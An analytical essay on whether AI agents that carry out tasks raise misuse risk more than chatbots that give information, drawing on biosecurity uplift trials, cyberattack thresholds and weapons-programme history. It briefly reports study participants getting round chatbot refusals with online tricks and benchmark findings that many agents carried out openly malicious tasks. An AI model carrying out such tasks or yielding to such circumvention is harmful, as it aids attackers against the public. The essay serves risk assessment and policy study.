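# Does AI that carries out tasks change misuse risk more than AI that only gives information?

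## Information, guidance and execution: what is being compared

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computers, defrauding people or making a weapon. The debate about it began with chatbots, which produce text that a person must still act on. Developers have since connected the language models behind chatbots to browsers, code interpreters, e-mail accounts and laboratory equipment, and run them in a loop in which the model takes a step, receives the result and takes the next step. Such systems are called agents. The automation argument is that agents change the nature of misuse risk, because they replace the skill, labour and helpers that a malicious person would otherwise need. Opponents reply that agents only make existing help more convenient, or that the hard parts of a harmful plan are ones that software cannot carry out.

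A harmless example, a shopkeeper who wants a website, shows what the two sides are comparing. She can read a manual and write the pages herself. She can paste an error message into a chatbot and get help with that error. She can let an agent write and test the code while she rents the web address, sets up the payment account and decides whether the result is good enough. Or she can type one sentence about what she sells and come back to a working online shop.

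The manual gives her information, meaning words, data or instructions that she must still act on. The chatbot gives her guidance, which is interactive information fitted to her situation. Writing and running files is execution, because the agent takes those steps itself. Only the one-sentence shop is end-to-end execution, in which the system carries a whole task from goal to result with no skilled human work in between.

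The difference between a manual and a chatbot is already larger than it may look. According to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a language model, unlike a search engine, can combine knowledge from many sources, put it in terms a non-expert can follow, and point out things the user did not know to ask about. The paper left open whether the models of that year taught better than a search engine.

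The border between guidance and execution is less clear. A chatbot that prints forty lines of working code has only produced text, and the shopkeeper still has to paste it in and press a key, but that takes no skill and the program does the rest. It seems more useful to ask what the person still has to do, and how hard that is, than to ask whether the output was text. On a computer that can be almost nothing, but in biology it is usually more, because somebody has to handle the material. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that biological designs produced with AI are digital predictions and do no physical harm until someone makes them. The gap between information and execution therefore differs from field to field, and a finding about computer attacks can't be applied to laboratory work without further argument.

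Counting the steps that AI carries out can also mislead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, AI executed 80–90% of the tactical operations. Whether that is close to end-to-end execution depends on what people did in the other 10–20%. A person who only clicks "approve" contributes little, but one who chooses the targets and helps the agent when it gets stuck may contribute most of the skill.

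### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, called the baseline. An uplift figure means little without its baseline. Suppose the shopkeeper needs forty hours with the manual, twenty with the chatbot and two with the agent (invented figures). She is twenty times as fast with the agent as with the manual, but only ten times as fast as with the chatbot. If the baseline is hiring a web designer, the agent may save her the fee but no time.

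Most research on misuse uses internet search without AI as its baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets it at "negligible or no use of AI". This baseline is right for testing whether AI adds to risk. But to test whether AI that carries out tasks adds more risk than AI that only gives information, the baseline needs to be the same person using a good chatbot.

Marginal risk is the wider notion, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. It comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who examined in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much models whose parameters anyone can download add to the risk of intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without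 the new technology, describes the defences already in place, presents the evidence of added risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish on its own that risk has increased.

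Kapoor and colleagues reached very different conclusions about two cases they assessed themselves. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk of sexualised images of real people made without consent to be considerable. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but a model adapted to the purpose made them much easier for non-experts to produce. Because an image generator produces the finished picture rather than instructions for making one, this case is closer to execution than most of the misuse researchers were studying then.

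AI companies' safety rules mix the two kinds of measure. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds at which companies say a model's skill at computer attacks calls for stronger safeguards. Microsoft's threshold concerns how much the model helps a person, with the wording "meaningful uplift to a low- to medium-skilled actor". One of OpenAI's concerns what the model can do, "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Amazon's combines the two, describing a moderately skilled person who can use the model to find valuable flaws and automate their exploitation. A model could reach one of these thresholds well before another.

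### Four factors of expected harm

To see where execution might matter, it helps to split expected harm into factors:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Risk modellers use much the same split. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to nine cyberattack scenarios and estimated that the AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of them. Each of the four factors contributed to the rise in different scenarios, and none accounted for most of it. These figures are tentative model estimates, not counts of attacks, and were offered partly to provoke criticism.

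An example with invented numbers shows why the split matters. Ten people make 10 attempts each, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Better information raises that chance to 2%. Execution keeps it at 2% but lets the same people make 100 attempts each.

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
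| Better information | 100 | 2% | 2 | 87% |
| Execution | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | nearly 100% |

Information alone would have to raise the chance of success to 20% to match the bottom row. In arithmetical terms, the automation argument is that advice mainly affects the chance of success, while execution can also affect the number of attempts, and the factors multiply.

But the conclusion depends on the tenfold rise in attempts, which the example assumes. An agent that succeeded only once in a thousand attempts would bring the expected number of successes back to 1, the baseline. If each attempt needs scarce materials or months of someone's time, cheap software may not produce ten times as many attempts. The factors also aren't independent, because more attempts give defenders more to notice, and newcomers drawn in by an agent may be worse at the parts it leaves to them. The right-hand column, which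 treats attempts as independent, matters for harms where a single success would be a catastrophe. For those harms, the invented numbers understate the effect of more attempts, because 87% leaves little room to rise. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, ten times as many attempts would make it nearly ten times as likely that somebody succeeds.

A more formal model shows how easily an analysis can leave this out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly risk from novices who try to produce a dangerous pathogen with an AI assistant's help. It uses the expected number of attempts *a*, the distribution *f*(*t*) of the time *t* that people invest in an attempt, and the chance of success *p*(*t*) given that time, once with the assistant and once without. Expected successes in a year are then

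*a* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

and subtracting the figure without the assistant from the figure with it gives the uplift. One of the model's stated assumptions is that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year. For a chatbot that is a fair simplification. For an agent it removes the very effect in dispute, since *a* might grow, and the time a person must invest to reach a given chance of success might fall.

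### The first studies: information and biological threats

Researchers first studied AI that gives information, starting with biology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in the sciences had one hour to find out whether GPT-4 and other chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and pointed the groups to published technical material. Safeguards did little to stop them. Two groups got round occasional refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third met no refusals.

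Soice and colleagues concluded in their abstract that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as someone credibly identified them. The evidence for this strong conclusion was thin. They described the study as "a qualitative classroom exercise", and it had no comparison group working without chatbots, so it could not measure how much the chatbots helped. They also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably walk a non-expert through the process.

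RAND, an American research institute, compared attack planning with and without a language model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three play malicious groups planning a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores using a geometric mean, so a plan with a 9 and a 1 received a 3 rather than the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

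Teams with a language model scored 3.30 on average and teams without one 3.52. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large if the models made no difference. No plan reached the range the experts called satisfactory.

With four internet-only teams against eight, though, the study could have missed a real effect of moderate size, and it tested models from the summer of 2023, one of which refused many detailed questions. Who sat on a team seemed to matter more than what software it had. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or of language models came lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen, despite having a model to help. Another extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, scored highest, but its chat logs pointed to diligent reading of the scientific literature as the reason. (It also skipped the formal round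 of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.)

OpenAI ran a larger trial the same winter, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse requests. Each participant completed five research tasks within a five-hour session, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had been written with AI help.

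Accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and on two of the tasks GPT-4 brought students up to the experts' internet-only level. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested, because no correction would have been needed. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics had objected to the correction for this reason, and added that the same differences might have reached significance with many more participants. "No significant uplift" was a fair report of the test but weak evidence that there was no uplift.

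None of this settled the question, even for AI that only gives information. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that current models do raise the risk. They also argued that safety assessments had put too much trust in tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and struggle to explain, as a barrier. In later trials, some participants have worked in a laboratory instead of at a desk.

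The three early studies covered only information and planning. The MIT groups reported what chatbots had told them, RAND's experts graded written plans, and OpenAI's graders marked written answers. Nobody made anything or had an AI system carry out tasks. OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's tools, including browsing and data analysis, for security. In the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues noted that their scoring covered only planning and that the laboratory work would probably be harder.

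OpenAI researchers found that dangerous instructions were easier to get online than they had expected, even without AI. Since bioterrorism was still rare, they inferred that the bottleneck was more likely access to a laboratory or expertise than information. They added that wider access to physical technology, such as cloud laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, could change the risk considerably.

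## The case that execution is a difference in kind

OpenAI inferred from its 2024 trial that would-be attackers lack expertise or a laboratory more than they lack information. If so, better information alone will not help them much, but an AI system that did an expert's work might. The automation argument builds on this idea. In its strongest form, it consists of four claims about such a system: it replaces the user's skill, corrects its own errors, replaces labour, and replaces helpers who might refuse or report the plan. Each claim could be true without the others, and they concern different factors of expected harm.

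### Skill, correction, labour and helpers

A person who can't program may get a program to run with a chatbot's guidance, but still has to understand enough to judge whether the advice worked. An agent that writes, runs and tests the program removes most of that requirement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that advanced agents bring computer attacks within reach of people and organisations that previously lacked the technical expertise. If so, agents increase the number of actors who can attempt an attack. They also raise the chance of success per attempt for anyone whose own skill was the weak point.

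Skill can also affect how much harm each successful attack does. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people in Tokyo with sarin, a nerve agent it had made itself. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the attack could have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands if the cult had carried out its original plan. It adds that today's language models and agents might have helped with the logistics. But the cult seems to have lacked a workable plan more than people to carry it out, so sound advice might have been enough to make the attack deadlier. The case is a reason to worry about AI in general, but it doesn't show that execution differs in kind from advice.

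The claim about error correction separates execution from guidance more clearly. A manual can't react when something unexpected happens. A chatbot can, if the user notices the failure, describes it accurately and carries out the remedy. An agent receives the result of each step directly and can try something else, which affects the chance of success per attempt. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 malicious tasks for testing agents and designed most of the simulated tools to allow this kind of correction. For example, an agent that makes up a file name gets a message that the file does not exist and can look for the right one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe a more general loop in which an agent's actions change its surroundings and those changes influence its later reasoning.

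Saving labour mainly increases the number of attempts each actor can make. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt takes ten hours of a person's time alone, five hours with a chatbot's guidance, and ten minutes of supervision with an agent. In 100 hours, the person can make 10 attempts alone, 20 with guidance and 600 with the agent. Harm per success can also rise if one operation reaches more victims, as when a fraudster's agents hold hundreds of conversations at once. These effects depend on how little supervision the agent needs. If its user has to spend five hours checking and fixing each attempt, the agent saves no more labour than the chatbot.

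Accomplices provide labour, but any of them might report the plan to the police. Suppose a plan needs five accomplices and each has a 10% chance of going to the police. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An AI agent that did all their work would remove that risk, making the plan more likely to succeed. It might also lead more people to attempt harm, since some who would like to do so know nobody they could ask for help. The weakness in this argument is that an AI company can also stop a plan, by training its models to refuse and by watching for misuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that many models would carry out openly malicious tasks, but a person planning a crime can't be sure that nobody is watching the account.

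### A chain of ten steps

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for a harmful plan to work. Li and colleagues use a ten-step attack plan to explain why agents are more dangerous than chatbots. They say the harm from a single piece of text is bounded, while an agent that works through the plan can do harm that builds up from step to step. But the agent can also fail at any of the ten steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

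| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 80%, with one retry of each failed step | 66% |
| 80%, with one retry that is half as effective | 28% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% is an improvement of less than a fifth, but it makes a ten-step chain more than five times as likely to succeed. Even a 1% relative improvement in every step makes the chain about 10% more likely to succeed. Longer chains are more sensitive. A fifty-step chain has about an 8% chance of success if each step is 95% reliable, and about a 60% chance if each step is 99% reliable.

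This is why gradual progress can look like a sudden change. Someone who tests only whether an agent completes the chain will see it fail nine times in ten when each step is 79% reliable, and succeed nine times in ten when each step is 99% reliable, though the agent may have improved steadily in between. A company that waited for the first reliable successes before adding safeguards would get little warning.

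The row with the retry matters most to the automation argument. A step now fails only if both tries fail, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so each step is 96% reliable and the chain succeeds about two times in three. That is slightly better than raising reliability to 95% without retries. Letting the same model act on the result of a failed step raises the chance of success sixfold. A second retry would raise that chance to 92%.

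A person following a chatbot's advice can also retry. Retrying gives an agent an advantage only if the person is slower to notice failures, worse at fixing them or quicker to give up. All three are plausible for a novice at a computer, but experiments are needed to measure the gap.

The 66% is also a high estimate, because it holds only if the agent detects every failure, the second try is as likely to work as the first, and the first failure did no damage. If any one of these conditions is not met half the time, a retry is only half as effective. Each step then succeeds 88% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 28% of the time.

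Undetected failure is a problem for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had an agent built on its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and failed to recognise that customers were exploiting its prices. An agent that mistakes such a loss for an ordinary sale has no reason to correct it. With better models and oversight tools, the agent did substantially better in Anthropic's offices later that year, but when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Its improvement may not have carried over well to a new setting, and an attacker's agent would often have to work in settings where its makers had never tested it.

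How easily an agent can retry a failed step depends on the field. It can rerun a faulty program in seconds. But a failed step may alert a defender, use up scarce material or take weeks, so the agent may get only one try.

Independence is the hardest assumption to judge, because dropping it can change the result in either direction. If an agent can do every step in 80% of plans and none of the steps in the other 20%, its average reliability per step is still 80%, but it completes the whole chain 80% of the time instead of 11%, and retries don't help. If nine steps in a chain are 99% reliable and the tenth is 5% reliable, the whole chain succeeds less than 5% of the time, and improving the nine easy steps hardly helps. The arithmetic therefore shows how execution could greatly change the chance of success, but whether it does so for a given harm depends on the hardest step.

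### How proponents put it

Some proponents claim only a difference of degree. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that language models "may pose a greater misuse risk" as agents. They contrast asking a chatbot how to make a bomb with telling an agent to order the ingredients, and say malicious people may become more interested in harmful actions than in "just extracting harmful outputs". Their evidence warrants the cautious "may". Each task in their study needed between two and eight simulated tools, and they describe the tasks as relatively easy and as falling short of "end-to-end capabilities of concern".

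Li and colleagues, who surveyed 40 sets of safety tests for agents, call the move from chatbots to agents "a qualitative shift" and write that the ability to act "transforms harmful knowledge into harmful operations". One of their reasons is that actions are irreversible: a company can filter out a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't call back an e-mail or a payment. This seems a better reason to worry about agents' accidents than about their misuse, because dangerous instructions can't be called back either once the wrong person has read them. The qualitative shift is also a premise of the survey, not a finding. In their experiment, Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four of the tests and found no sign that the tests agreed on which models were safest, but they did not compare agents with chatbots.

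Gardhouse and colleagues come closest to saying what the difference in kind would be. They argue that existing regulation is based on the assumption that an AI system's impact "is necessarily mediated by human users", and that agents break this assumption by definition. That is correct, and it matters for deciding who is legally responsible for an act that no person took. But the same definition covers the vending-machine agent, so we can't tell from the lack of a human intermediary alone how large or harmful an agent's effects will be.

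The most widely discussed statement is "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He warns that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people" (quoted in Transformer). He fears that there may be many such people and that, given an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. He adds that people who already have the expertise could do more damage than before.

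A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one person in a million wants to commit mass murder with a pathogen, one in a thousand has the skill, and the two traits are unrelated. A hundred people want to do it, but the expected number who also have the skill is 0.1. If AI supplied all the skill, that number would rise to 100. This thousandfold increase in one factor of expected harm would be much larger than most of the other effects considered here.

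The history of biological attacks fits this picture but doesn't confirm it. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks are extremely rare. This may be because skilled people seldom want to kill, as Amodei's reasoning requires, or because people who want to kill seldom choose biology, in which case the hundred in the example should be far fewer. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

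It is also unclear whether Amodei's example is about execution. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him imagining AI "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist who can be walked through the process". Someone who is walked through a process still carries it out, so the AI in this example is giving guidance, however expert. Elsewhere Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", fast and able to act, which is much closer to the automation argument. Trials of novices with a chatbot can test the first picture but provide little evidence about the second.

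### The distinction in developers' thresholds

AI companies have had to turn the distinction into rules, because their safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels that almost exactly match a difference of degree and a difference in kind. A model reaches High if it can "significantly increase existing risk vectors" for severe harm, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" for such harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

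| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the full process of making a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" |
| Computer attacks | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or devising and executing novel attacks from a high-level goal |

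In biology, the line between High and Critical falls roughly where the automation argument would put it, with guidance for novices rated High and end-to-end execution rated Critical. But execution is only one of two routes to Critical. A model could also reach it without operating any equipment, by enabling an expert to develop something new.

For computer attacks, however, end-to-end execution already appears at High, among the things that increase existing risks. Critical differs from High in how well defended the targets are, how new the methods are, and how little direction the model needs. Under this scheme, an agent that ran ordinary attacks from start to finish would be a larger version of a familiar threat. OpenAI also lists "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions undirected, only as a subject for further research and sets no threshold for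 it.

OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not bring it about at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. A known attack that became a hundred times cheaper would qualify, so a difference in degree can be enough to make a harm "new". That rule is sensible for a company that wants to prevent harm, but it does not settle whether execution differs in kind.

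OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, has three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models in the lowest tier gather public information and may give step-by-step guidance, but offer little advantage over a search engine. Models in the middle tier give help that resembles direct contact with an expert and lets novices solve problems. The example for the top tier is a model that "autonomously executes [the] full design-acquisition-production-deployment pipeline". The example goes beyond the tier's description, which requires only that the model complete the engineering or synthesis. A system could meet that description and still leave a person to obtain the materials and use the result.

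OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in computer security. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that by 7 August the company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. It restated the threshold, including the phrase "without human intervention", but summarised Astra's ability as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". The phrases differ, because someone who chooses the target or restarts a stalled agent is intervening without guiding each step. Thresholds with this wording need a rule about how much human help counts as intervention.

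Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, so the wording may change. OpenAI was still using the Critical level on 5 November, when it released a Critical-rated model specialised for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

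Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, test their models for biological uplift, according to Transformer. These tests measure how much a model helps a person. An agent that did nearly all the work would presumably get a higher score on the same scale, and the score might not clearly show the point at which the person became unnecessary. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it acknowledged that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world.

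### What would establish a difference in kind

A perfect adviser would answer every question instantly and correctly but carry out no tasks. Someone with such an adviser would still have to do the work themselves, in the hours they have and with whatever accomplices they can recruit. If this person could achieve everything an agent can, given somewhat more time or effort, then execution makes a difference of degree, though possibly a very large one. The shopkeeper, for example, could still build her website with the adviser's help, but it would take her longer. However, no advice would enable her to play a violin concerto tonight if she had never held a violin.

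The automation argument establishes a difference in kind only if there are harms that a person would have almost no chance of causing with perfect advice but a real chance of causing with an agent. An agent's skill could make that difference when a plan includes steps that people can't learn from words in the time they have. Its labour could do so when a plan needs more hours than one person has, because even perfect advice can't make more attempts succeed than the person has time to make. An agent could also replace helpers when a plan needs several people and nobody is willing to join. Error correction is the least promising of the four, because a perfect adviser could tell the person how to recover from any failure that the person could report.

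The steep curve of the ten-step chain does not meet this standard by itself. It shows that small improvements in reliability have a large effect, but better advice can also make a person's steps more reliable. An agent that carries out most of a plan is not enough either. If nine steps run perfectly and the tenth still requires human skill, an unskilled attacker's chance of success is their chance of getting the tenth step right.

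## The case that execution is a difference of degree

Even a perfect adviser could help an unskilled attacker only as far as the missing skill can be taught in words. People who deny that execution is a difference in kind disagree sharply about how far that is. Some think words can teach little, and that the debate overstates the danger from AI. They argue that would-be attackers lack hands-on skill, materials, organisation or the wish to do harm, and that an agent at a computer supplies none of these. Others think the danger is already here because words can teach most of the missing skill. In their view, a chatbot has already removed much of the barrier, and an agent only goes further along the same scale.

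### Why state weapons programmes were slow

The main evidence that words alone give little help in making biological weapons comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies these weapons at George Mason University and has interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers of the Soviet and American programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she traced the belief that such weapons are easy to make to the way analysts think about nuclear ones. Analysts judge a nuclear programme by its materials because enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to get. The materials and equipment for biological work have civilian uses and are on sale, so analysts who judged biological weapons the same way concluded that they must be easy to make. Her interviews pointed to knowledge as the real barrier.

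Ouagrham-Gormley's clearest case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is an anthrax weapon that the Soviet Union designed at a Russian institute and produced at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The Stepnogorsk staff were trained and had state money, samples and the designers' extensive written protocols, but production still took five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the local equipment, conditions and expertise took three additional years of testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original design.

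She gives similar figures for other facilities in the interview. The Soviet centre Vector recruited leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn the work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her that they had started from nothing and needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. Experience with one organism helped little with the next, so a group that failed and switched organisms had to start again.

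These figures rest on participants' memories, and people may overrate expertise they spent a career acquiring. But one of her stories suggests that they underrate it. A Russian scientist told her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon, and changed his mind only when she asked him to go through the stages one by one. American veterans did the same.

Ouagrham-Gormley applies this reasoning to AI. A novice can't tell which of a model's instructions are wrong, and even flawless instructions don't give the reader manual skill or the judgement to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. Transformer reports similar results from exercises in which Google and Anthropic had experts try to get biological help from Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6. In general, such models sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. Ouagrham-Gormley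 also criticises most assessments for stopping at the design of an organism, because making a weapon involves several later stages that each need different skills. An agent that designed the organism perfectly would still leave those stages to its user.

Secrecy makes the work harder still. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge within it. In a review of her later book with the same main title (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Egert listed traits the covert programmes shared, including members chosen for loyalty over competence, decisions driven by fear, and structures designed to avoid detection.

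This part of her evidence gives the automation argument some support. If secret groups fail partly because they can't recruit competent people or let them talk freely, an agent would ease that problem in a way that advice doesn't, because nobody has to recruit it. But it would help only with work it can do, and much of the work in these programmes was manual.

Another reviewer in the roundtable, Jacques Hymans, objected that the book never defines success. Armies want weapons that they can aim and that spare their own troops, but someone who wants to kill at random needs neither feature. Hymans noted that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. The book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, so years of failure to build a military weapon don't show that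 mass killing was impossible. But the leak came from a state facility with trained staff, which makes it weak evidence about what amateurs could do, and Hymans called the lone terrorist with a basement workshop "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

### Why attacks are rare

In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) recalled that audiences at his talks almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if the process was so easy. He had never been satisfied with his own answer. According to Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

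Difficulty is one explanation, but Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals, adds that biological weapons are a poor choice for almost any purpose. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, or protect their own side without giving the plan away. Bombs, guns and computer attacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI makes those attacks easier to plan too, so in her view it has not yet changed which weapon a rational attacker would choose. Her argument doesn't settle whether AI will increase the total number of attacks.

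Estimates of how many people could do the biological work vary widely. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought that including private companies might raise the figure by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one late step is and whether colleagues would notice.

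Suppose, using the invented rate from earlier, that one person in a million wants to carry out such an attack, and that skill and motive are unrelated. With Sharkey's highest figure of about 30,000 capable people, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.03. With Montague's figure, it is less than 0.0001. We would expect almost no attacks under either figure, so the record of attacks can't be used to determine which is right.

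Steph Batalis of CSET made a similar point to Transformer, saying that history contains fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents them. Terrorism with ordinary weapons offers many more cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Norway's Anders Brevik* counted about 98,000 terrorist incidents since 1970, of which 118, or 0.12%, killed more than 100 people. Explosives and guns are much easier to use than pathogens, yet attackers very rarely kill on that scale. Some must have tried and failed, but many probably never tried. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, told Transformer that most people have no wish to commit terrorism.

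But people may be more likely to want to do harm if it looks easy. Egert quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that his organisation considered biological weapons because its enemies kept warning how simple such weapons were to produce. If people are drawn to attacks with a reputation for being easy, AI agents could increase the number of attempts even where they can't do the work, though most of the additional attempts would presumably fail.

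### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who work on AI at Princeton University, argue that the main defence against misuse lies outside the AI model. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology that people and organisations will continue to control. They expect it to change the labour market slowly, because companies must first build products and reorganise their work. They acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the institute, that this delay does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker has no organisation to reform before doing harm. They judge misuse risk by whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and by how well society prepares.

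They use the history of computer security as a precedent. The automated searches for software flaws that Kapoor and colleagues assessed in 2024 had long helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Worms, programs that spread through networks by themselves, caused billions of dollars in damage, and fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society responded with faster repairs, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws, and did not restrict access to computers.

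Software has carried out computer attacks for decades, which supports the view that execution is a difference of degree. But a worm can do only what its author wrote into it, while an agent can try something else when a defence stops it. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk during the next transition.

In biology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to the steps that come after any help from a model, such as obtaining materials, getting access to equipment and applying tacit know-how. Governments can act on these steps now by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker used AI. *AI safety is not a model property* gives a simpler reason not to rely on the model for defence. A model can write a persuasive e-mail without breaking any rule, and the e-mail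 may then be used for marketing or for fraud, so the defence has to be where the attacker uses it.

This argument holds up fairly well when applied to agents, because a supplier can refuse an order whether a person or a program placed it. It is weaker where a harmful plan passes no such checkpoint, or where one success would be intolerable. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) argues for restricting what models can do when the potential harm is large and later stages are hard to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

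### The claim that guidance is already enough

Brent and McKelvey reject the premise that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. Their main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right extremist who killed 77 people with a bomb and guns in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, summarises their argument. Breivik had no scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. He took the project from the first idea to a working bomb and kept notes that were partly a laboratory record and partly a manual for others. The notes show that he had to choose between methods, work around practical constraints and repeatedly find out why something had failed, rather than simply follow instructions.

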